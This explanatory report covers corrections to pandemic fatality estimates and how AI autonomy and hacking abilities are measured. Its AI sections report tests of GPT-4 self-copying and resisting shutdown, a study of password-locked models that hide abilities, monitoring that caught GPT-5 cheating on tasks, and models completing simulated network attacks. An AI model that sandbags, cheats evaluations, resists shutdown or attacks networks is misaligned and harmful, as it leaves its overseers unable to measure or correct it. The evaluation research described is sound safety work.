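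Missed deaths may also explain why some estimates are lower than 0.02%. New Zealand's 35 known deaths among an estimated 782,000 infections give an IFR of 0.0045%. Presanis and colleagues pointed out that New York had reported 996 hospital patients and 53 deaths, while New Zealand had reported 972 hospital patients and 16 deaths. New York had made a special effort to find deaths from the virus, including those outside hospital.

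Researchers eventually published at least 77 estimates for whole populations, in 50 studies, ranging from less than 1 death per 100,000 cases to more than 10,000. Much of the spread came from differences in how they defined a case. Estimates reached 13,500 deaths per 100,000 laboratory-confirmed cases and 1,200 per 100,000 people with symptoms, but stayed between 1 and 10 per 100,000 infections. Even Van Kerkhove and colleagues' estimate of 20 per 100,000 is above that last range, probably because they used modelled deaths instead of confirmed ones.

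Many governments had to decide how much vaccine to buy in June 2009, when the estimates still allowed for a pandemic as severe as those of 1957 and 1968, according to *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*. More accurate estimates came only in late August, after the first epidemics in the Southern Hemisphere.

### COVID-19: two errors in opposite directions

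In early March 2020, one figure put COVID-19 deaths at 3.4% of known cases. RAND's *Estimates of COVID-19's Fatality Rate Might Change. And Then Change Again* (2020) attributed it to reports from China. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the figure "certainly an overestimate" and expected a global rate below 1%. But China's crude case fatality rate rose from 2.3% on 11 February to 3.9% on 10 March, so someone who remembered SARS could reasonably have concluded that 3.4% was too low.

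A correction for delay alone supported that conclusion. In *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020*, Mizumoto and Chowell (2020) corrected the CFR for cases reported by 11 February. This raised it from 4.2% to 12.2% in Wuhan, where the epidemic began, and from 0.4% to 0.9% in China outside Hubei, the province around Wuhan. They attributed the gap between the two areas mainly to a probable breakdown of health care in Wuhan, but warned that missed mild cases could be inflating their estimates. Wuhan's crude CFR of 4.2% was closer to later estimates of the IFR than the corrected figure, because the biases from delay and missed mild cases had partly cancelled out.

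Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, corrected for both. They began with 1,023 deaths among 44,672 laboratory-confirmed cases in China, a crude case fatality ratio (CFR) of 2.29%.

They first corrected for the delay between first symptoms and death. They had dates for only 24 early deaths, and because quick deaths are overrepresented in a growing epidemic, they allowed for growth of 14% a day. They estimated a mean delay of 18.8 days, but the data were compatible with a mean anywhere from 16 to 50 days. They could narrow that range to between 17 and 19 days only after the Chinese epidemic had declined. The correction raised the CFR to 3.67%, even though they had also added patients diagnosed without a laboratory test, which by itself lowers the ratio.

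The second correction was for missed cases. Verity and colleagues assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus. If so, the ages of identified patients should match those of the population, and a shortage of younger patients probably meant that the authorities had missed some. Outside Wuhan, people aged 50 to 59 had the most identified cases per person, so the researchers treated that group as fully counted and scaled up the others. They scaled up Wuhan's cases further because its overwhelmed hospitals had missed more. These adjustments lowered the CFR to 1.38%.

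The estimate of total infections, including unconfirmed ones, was based on six flights that took foreign residents out of Wuhan around the end of January. Of 689 passengers, 6 (0.87%) tested positive. The same rate in a city of 11 million would mean about 96,000 people had the virus at that time, whereas Wuhan had confirmed fewer than 20,000 cases in total by 11 February. Accounting for the unconfirmed infections gave an infection fatality rate (IFR) of 0.66%. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.39% to 1.33%, because the estimate depended on six infected passengers.

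| Age | Crude CFR | CFR corrected for delay | CFR corrected for delay and missed cases | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 2.29% | 3.67% | 1.38% | 0.66% |
| Under 60 | 0.63% | 1.01% | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| 60 and over | 5.96% | 9.49% | 6.38% | 3.28% |
| 80 and over | 14.8% | 23.3% | 13.4% | 7.8% |

For people aged 60 and over, the two corrections to the CFR almost cancelled out, and the crude figure had been slightly too low. For people under 60, the crude figure had been twice as high as it should have been, because the authorities had missed far more of their cases. The direction of the error therefore depended on age group as well as date.

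The weakest assumption is probably that the authorities outside Wuhan had found every case among people in their fifties. Verity and colleagues acknowledged that if some cases had been missed, both the CFR and the IFR were lower than they estimated. They also disagreed with Mizumoto and Chowell about why Wuhan's ratio was so high. They found that the CFR among patients in other countries was similar to their corrected figure for China, which suggested that Wuhan's high ratio came more from missed cases than from poor care.

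### What settled the estimates

Researchers can avoid severe-case bias by testing everyone in a group, ill or not. Japan did this on the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship carrying 3,711 people. Tests found 712 infections, and 10 of those people had died by 25 March 2020, an infection fatality rate of 1.4%. That is twice the estimate for China, but the passengers were much older. Verity and colleagues' age-specific rates implied that 2.8% of those infected would have died by that date, so the rates were too high for this group. Better medical care after the ship returned could explain the difference, or data from the repatriation flights out of Wuhan could have led the researchers to underestimate the number of mild infections.

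Complete groups are usually too small for a precise estimate. With ten deaths, the 95% interval for the ship ran from 0.7% to 2.6%. In 2009, investigators surveyed La Gloria, a Mexican village of 1,575 people where 616 fell ill in an outbreak that included the new flu. They attributed no deaths to the outbreak. This ruled out a fatality ratio above about 0.6%, but there were too few cases to distinguish 0.4% from 0.02%.

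Antibody surveys cover far more people. Researchers take blood from a random sample of the population and look for antibodies, which show a past infection even in people who never felt ill. By August 2020, researchers using such surveys had estimated the IFR at roughly 0.5% to 1%, according to WHO's *Estimating mortality from COVID-19* (2020). Verity and colleagues' March estimate of 0.66% was within that range. Crude CFRs still varied between countries from less than 0.1% to more than 25%.

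These antibody surveys can also be wrong. Before the 2009 pandemic, 5% of people, and 14% of those aged 65 and over, already had antibodies that reacted to the new flu virus, so a single survey afterwards would have overstated its spread. Surveys can also miss infections, because some infected people never develop detectable antibodies and others lose them with time. False positives distort the results most early on, when few people have been infected. If 1% of people have had the virus and the test wrongly flags 1% of the others, the estimated number of infections is about twice the true number, and the estimated IFR is about half the true rate.

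Even after a survey has established the number of infections, researchers must follow patients to the end of their illness to learn how many die. Counting only patients who have already died or recovered can make the death rate look too high or too low, depending on the disease. COVID-19 patients who died did so after about 18 days on average, while survivors left hospital after about 25, so deaths were overrepresented in early counts. With flu, mild cases recover within about a week but fatal ones often last longer, so Garske and colleagues expected this method to give too low a figure. It had worked fairly well for SARS because deaths and recoveries took similar amounts of time.

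Garske and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the case fatality ratio (CFR) with less data. Health authorities would follow the first cases closely to learn what share go into hospital, then follow a larger number of hospital patients to learn what share die, and multiply the two shares. Suppose 5% of cases go into hospital and the CFR is 0.5%. If the authorities divided deaths by cases, they would need detailed data on 3,200 cases to estimate the CFR to within about half its value. With the two-step method, they would need 425 early cases and 500 hospital patients. The method works only if doctors keep admitting the same kinds of patients and the first few hundred cases include the mild ones.

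### Why a lower ratio did not mean a small danger

Total deaths depend on how many people catch the disease as well as on the IFR. Verity and colleagues expected about 80% of people to catch COVID-19 in an epidemic without countermeasures. With an IFR of 0.66%, that means about 5,300 deaths per million people in a population with China's age structure. Applying the 3.4% to the same number of infections would have given 27,000. The correction cut expected deaths by four fifths, but they were still about 110 times the toll of swine flu, which infected 24% of people and killed 0.02% of those infected, or 48 per million people.

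SARS killed about 17% of its identified patients in Hong Kong but spread to few people. COVID-19 had a case fatality rate less than a tenth as high. Yet by 28 February 2020, Mizumoto and Chowell noted, it had killed 2,858 people in China, already far more than SARS killed in its whole outbreak. Finding more mild infections lowered the estimated risk to each infected person but not the number of deaths. It also showed that the virus had spread further than the case counts suggested.

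The IFR can rise if a virus spreads widely enough to overwhelm hospitals. Verity and colleagues estimated that 1% of infected people in their twenties would need hospital care, rising to 18% of those aged 80 and over. They warned that if 50% to 80% of the population caught the virus, even the most advanced health systems would probably be overwhelmed. Presanis and colleagues had seen the same danger in swine flu. About five times as many American patients had needed intensive care or a ventilator as had died, so the virus could have killed four to five times as many people in places without such care.

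## Autonomous software work: test scores and workplace results

Published estimates of how much software work AI can do by itself have risen enormously since 2023. Most of the rise came from newer models, and only a small part from higher scores when old models were retested. Researchers have also found estimates that were too high. Human reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed automatic tests, and in one trial AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

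### The first verdict on GPT-4

Early in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get money, rent servers, copy itself onto them and keep running after people tried to shut it down, all without human help. The team, which later became METR, gave the model scaffolding and concluded that it could do some of these steps, though not reliably, but could not complete the whole process unaided. Barnes, who led the team, wrote in March 2023 that existing systems were not capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

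The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the version that OpenAI later released, so better methods of drawing out the model's abilities might have changed the conclusion. Later that year, the same group tested four simple agents (language models with scaffolding) on 12 tasks related to self-copying. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that their tests could not rule out the ability to self-copy in near-future models.

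### GPT-4 with better training and better agents

In March 2024 METR published an attempt to estimate how large a safety margin testers should leave for improvements made to a model after its first test. METR ran versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one, or keeping a program running while another program tried to stop it. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the total score.

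The researchers first measured the effect of post-training, which is what a developer does to a model after its initial training on text, such as teaching it to follow instructions. With simple scaffolding, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before any post-training (plus or minus 2 points), and OpenAI's June 2023 version completed 30% (plus or minus 6). The researchers then kept that version and improved the agent around it. They rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. They also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. These changes raised the score to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the gain was not statistically significant.

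OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 improved METR's best agent. Anyone who tested only the raw model would have missed roughly a model generation's worth of ability. Testers who started from a well-trained version seemed to miss much less, but METR called this result inconclusive and expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

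The gap between 5% and 30% may be exaggerated, because the researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on the later GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one. But the gap could also be too small, because they could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's own service, and few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy gains. Scaffolding can also hurt performance, as two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model.

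Only the last eight points clearly reflect better measurement, because the model stayed the same. The first 25 reflect both elicitation and new versions of the model from OpenAI. Neither gain gives much reason to doubt the 2023 verdict. The best agent still failed 62% of tasks that METR had chosen to be moderately easy, and copying itself and covering its own costs would have been much harder.

### Converting a gain into training compute

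A gain of eight percentage points is hard to interpret, because it might be trivial on one test and enormous on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing such gains as the extra training compute that would have the same effect. Suppose *S*(*C*) is the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and a technique such as better prompting raises it to *S*′(*C*). The compute-equivalent gain is the number *k* for which

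*S*(*kC*) = *S*′(*C*)

If a technique raises a model's score from 30% to 38%, and reaching 38% without it would take five times the training compute, then *k* is 5. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a *k* above 5, in line with the gains the UK AI Security Institute cites. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

These figures are compatible with METR's small gain from better agents, though they look much larger. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques on the kinds of task they were designed for, and inventors rarely publish techniques that fail. METR tested its improvements on a mix of tasks, with a model that OpenAI had already trained to use tools. A single *k* can also mislead because the gain depends on the task. For example, a calculator is worth a lot of training compute on arithmetic problems but none on translation.

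### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

METR could measure how much its agents improved, but not how much of GPT-4's ability they still failed to use. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues measured this kind of gap in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the results with the same model's performance with it.

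The researchers used passwords to hide models' abilities in programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not recover these abilities, and guessing the password helped only if the guess was very close. Fine-tuning worked far better. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had a different password.

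Fine-tuning recovered much less of a model's hidden ability when the examples were poor. Models trained on a weaker model's answers surpassed that model, but often stayed well below their own hidden level however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company had fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Even with good examples, fine-tuning also failed to fully recover the ability to find mistakes in code, probably because the model could not imitate the examples well.

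Where no good examples exist, testers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism, provided the answers the model gave while locked were good enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. A model locked into producing random output learned nothing.

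*The Elicitation Game* made password-locked abilities harder to recover by hiding them with circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing. Only fine-tuning recovered the best-hidden programming ability, and combining several techniques worked better than using one. Prompting recovered multiple-choice answers in that experiment but not in the one by Greenblatt and colleagues, who had trained their multiple-choice model to ignore worked examples in the prompt. How well a method works therefore depends partly on how the ability was hidden, and nobody knows which kind of hiding, if any, a real model would resemble. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models with the lock built in from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that got it afterwards, which suggests that fine-tuning may be harder than it looks.

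Testers of real models can also look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI system to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped the testers conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing so. The check also revealed many cases of cheating, which inflates a score if nobody notices.

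### Code that passes tests but fails review

Even when an AI system passes a test without cheating, the result can overstate the quality of its work. Automatic tests usually check whether a program produces the right output, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

In August 2025, METR compared automatic test results with human review. It gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects, and the model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. Researchers who read the code judged none of it ready to use as it was. In a larger comparison that used SWE-bench, a popular test built from real bug reports, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed, mostly for poor quality and for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI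 Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Rejected code may need only a little more work, but a company that expected to use all the passing code unchanged would have expected about twice as much usable code as it got.

Measuring people at work shows more directly whether AI saves time. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial with 16 developers. They worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

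The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The slowdown applies to a narrow group of programmers, who knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from a quick answer. They spent time writing prompts, waiting, and correcting code that did not meet their standards. A newcomer to the same project might have saved time. The programmers' mistaken beliefs matter more widely, because many claims about AI's usefulness rely on users' own reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

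METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gave results from a follow-up trial of how much newer AI tools speed up developers. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both intervals included zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. The shift from a slowdown to a probable speed-up mainly reflects changes in the tools and in people's skill with them, so it does not show that the first trial was wrong about the tools of early 2025.

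By November 2026 METR was testing a study design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not show how much either helps compared with having no AI.

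### Task lengths from two hours to more than sixteen

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, provides the longest series of comparable scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Opus 4.6, released ten months after o3, reached about twelve hours. This 6.5-fold increase implies a doubling about every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same pace.

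A model's time horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third or so, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Newer models improved faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully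 and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered.

The length of a task is itself uncertain. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded, but for some tasks it has to rely on expert guesses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. The average also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because it leaves out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

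| Reason for a different horizon | Size | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing METR's statistical mistake (March 2026) | up to 20% lower | Correction |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | Proposed correction |
| Systematic error in human times | up to 2.3 times higher or lower | Possible error |
| Going from o3 to Opus 4.6 | 6.5 times higher | Newer model |

If the doubling time is four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and mean that the true growth was faster.

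In November Kinniment and colleagues updated the series with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement, as Newsroom America reported. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

### From task lengths to work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

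A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of only a few hours. At the time, the best models had horizons of more than 16 hours on METR's tests, too long for the tests to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at a success rate of 80% and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

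Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's human times come from contractors who are new to the code, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's times are for staff who know the systems, that difference alone could reduce a gap of 33 times to between 2 and 7 times. This adjustment is rough because Kwa and colleagues compared only a few problems. OpenAI's figure also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers assign harder work as they come to trust the agents, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

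Still, some of the gap is probably real. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI ability.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and those models may share Claude's blind spots. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily make research a quarter faster, since people may still have to do the slowest parts. Rating errors could make the 26% too high or too low, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from under 1%, so most of the increase probably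 came from better models and from staff giving them more work.

METR then examined the pace of Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). The result surprised METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, the first author of the password-locked study, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR is right, those expectations were too low, though the top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's interval.

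Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR saw more of a company's internal data than the testers of GPT-4 had in 2023, but its estimate still spans more than a factor of two.

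## Hacking: test scores and real attacks from 2024 to 2026

The first scores for AI hacking, published in 2023 and early 2024, were much too low for the models tested. Researchers who re-ran the tests with ordinary tools raised one score twentyfold. Since then, new models have improved so fast that corrections to old scores matter less. A few early claims were too high, mainly because they were based on small sets of easy targets. Harm from AI hacking has grown more slowly than the models' hacking ability. In November 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were using cheap tools against well-known weaknesses.

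### Meta's tests and Google's second attempt

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. One part measured whether a model could exploit a flaw in a program, meaning use the flaw to make the program do something it should not. Meta randomly generated short programs, each with a flaw and a known solution, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The models did badly. On the database tests, GPT-4 scored 20% and most others zero. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that these models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence, though they expected the ability to grow with general programming skill.

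In June, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, disputed the scores. Glazunov and Brand (2024) pointed out that Meta's set-up showed the model a program and required a single answer, with no written reasoning and no chance to run anything. Human researchers test a guess, look at the result and try again. Project Zero's own system, Naptime, let a model browse the code, do calculations in a scripting language and watch the program run, for up to 16 steps. It also gave the model up to 20 separate attempts and checked each one automatically.

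GPT-4 Turbo's scores on two groups of tests show how much each change mattered. A perfect score is 1.00. In the harder tests, the model has to make a program crash.

| Set-up | Simple memory tests | Harder memory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's set-up, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| With better crash detection, one attempt | – | 0.32 |
| No tools, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Tools, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
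| Tools, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The same, without an unintended shortcut | – | 0.55 |

On the simple tests, most of the gain came from the tools. They raised the score by 0.69 when the model had one attempt and by 0.80 when it had 20, out of a total rise of 0.98. Barnett and Thiergart cite the single-attempt result as a rise from 5% to 71%, using the starting score of 0.05 that Meta published for this model rather than the 0.02 from Project Zero's repeat. The scores include half marks for partial solutions, and in Project Zero's repeats of Meta's set-up, no model fully solved a simple test, even in 20 attempts.

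The breakdown is different on the harder tests, where the score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. About a quarter of that rise (0.16 points) came from a better way of detecting crashes, which has no obvious connection to tools. Project Zero added it to make the results more consistent. After that, tools alone added 0.04 and extra attempts alone added 0.10, but the two together added 0.44. Neither change alone explains that gain, because extra attempts helped much more once the model could check its guesses.

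Project Zero also found an error that had made scores too high. Many of the harder programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76, the first published correction, to 0.55.

Tools did little for weak models. With 20 attempts at the simple tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 without tools and 0.21 with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with tools, and up to 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to look for a flaw and exploit it. Because the improvement depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, no fixed multiplier would have corrected all the first scores.

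The new scores hardly changed the assessment of the danger. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work, since the test programs were small and always contained a flaw. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how, five months later, Naptime's successor found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. This one discovery did not prove that models could do researchers' daily work, but the flaw was in real software rather than a test program.

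### A school-level benchmark

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, found a similar gap in InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in a test by the benchmark's creators, and in March 2024 Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. In December 2024 Palisade reported 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024).

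The rise from 29% to 95% comes partly from newer models and partly from a change in the test. The later researchers dropped 15 of the 100 puzzles because technical problems, mostly unreachable websites, made them impossible for an agent to solve. Dropping them raises GPT-4's score from 40 out of 100 to 40 out of 85, or 47%.

A cleaner comparison uses only GPT-4o. It solved 26 of the 85 puzzles (31%) with the benchmark's original agent and one attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. It solved 79 (93%) with five attempts, more steps, extra software and prompts that made it reason and plan before acting. The whole gain took a few weeks of fairly ordinary engineering. Undoing any one of the improvements lowered the final score by only two to eight puzzles.

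Some of the answers may have come from memory. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without working on the puzzles, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which may mean the puzzles were easy, but the researchers suspected that the training data included part of the benchmark. Leaving out all nine would barely change the 95% if the best agent had also solved them, but memorised solutions may have helped in subtler ways on other puzzles.

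### A claim that was too high

While Meta's scores were too low, another result from April 2024 made GPT-4 look more dangerous than it was. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested it on 15 publicly known flaws in real software. Given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%), while every other model they tried exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one.

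The sample was only 15 flaws, and it was not random, because the researchers needed flaws they could reproduce. Even with a random sample of that size, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, raised a more serious objection in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Other people had already published working exploits for most of the flaws, and the agent could search the web, so it might have been finding and assembling existing material. That would save a criminal time, but it is a different skill from working out an attack.

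A broader test a year later gave much lower rates. *CVE-Bench* (2025), by a group that included some of the same researchers, tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best one exploited at most 13%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later flaws were all severe and the agents and models differed. But a drop that large, with models at least as good, suggests that the 87% rate reflected the choice of those 15 flaws more than agents' ability to exploit published flaws in general.

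### Longer tests, higher scores

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on a task, often by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because most models soon got stuck. Then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security-testing company Irregular gave newer models much higher token limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. On about 8% of the institute's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

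Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. A run with the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a criminal could easily afford more than many evaluators had spent. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no sign of a plateau.

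Older models gained less from a higher cap, so short tests had not underestimated them by much. As models got better at long tasks, an evaluator who kept the same cap to make scores comparable from year to year would have understated both the newest models' abilities and the speed of progress. The effect may be weaker outside hacking. The Decoder reported that it is strongest where an agent can check its own work. A hacking agent usually can, because it can see whether an attack has succeeded.

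AISI raised its estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is improving. The institute measures a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software work, but at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The new estimate may still understate the best models' progress because it relies on tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. That cap may be too low, since an agent can use millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

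### From a weak test network to a hardened one

To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than just solve single puzzles, AISI also builds simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research.

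| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not solved | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against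 a well-defended company.

AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which was the first to complete both ranges. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports a rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts, which could easily be chance. Solving Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, though the earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, so success on that range was not limited to one developer's model.

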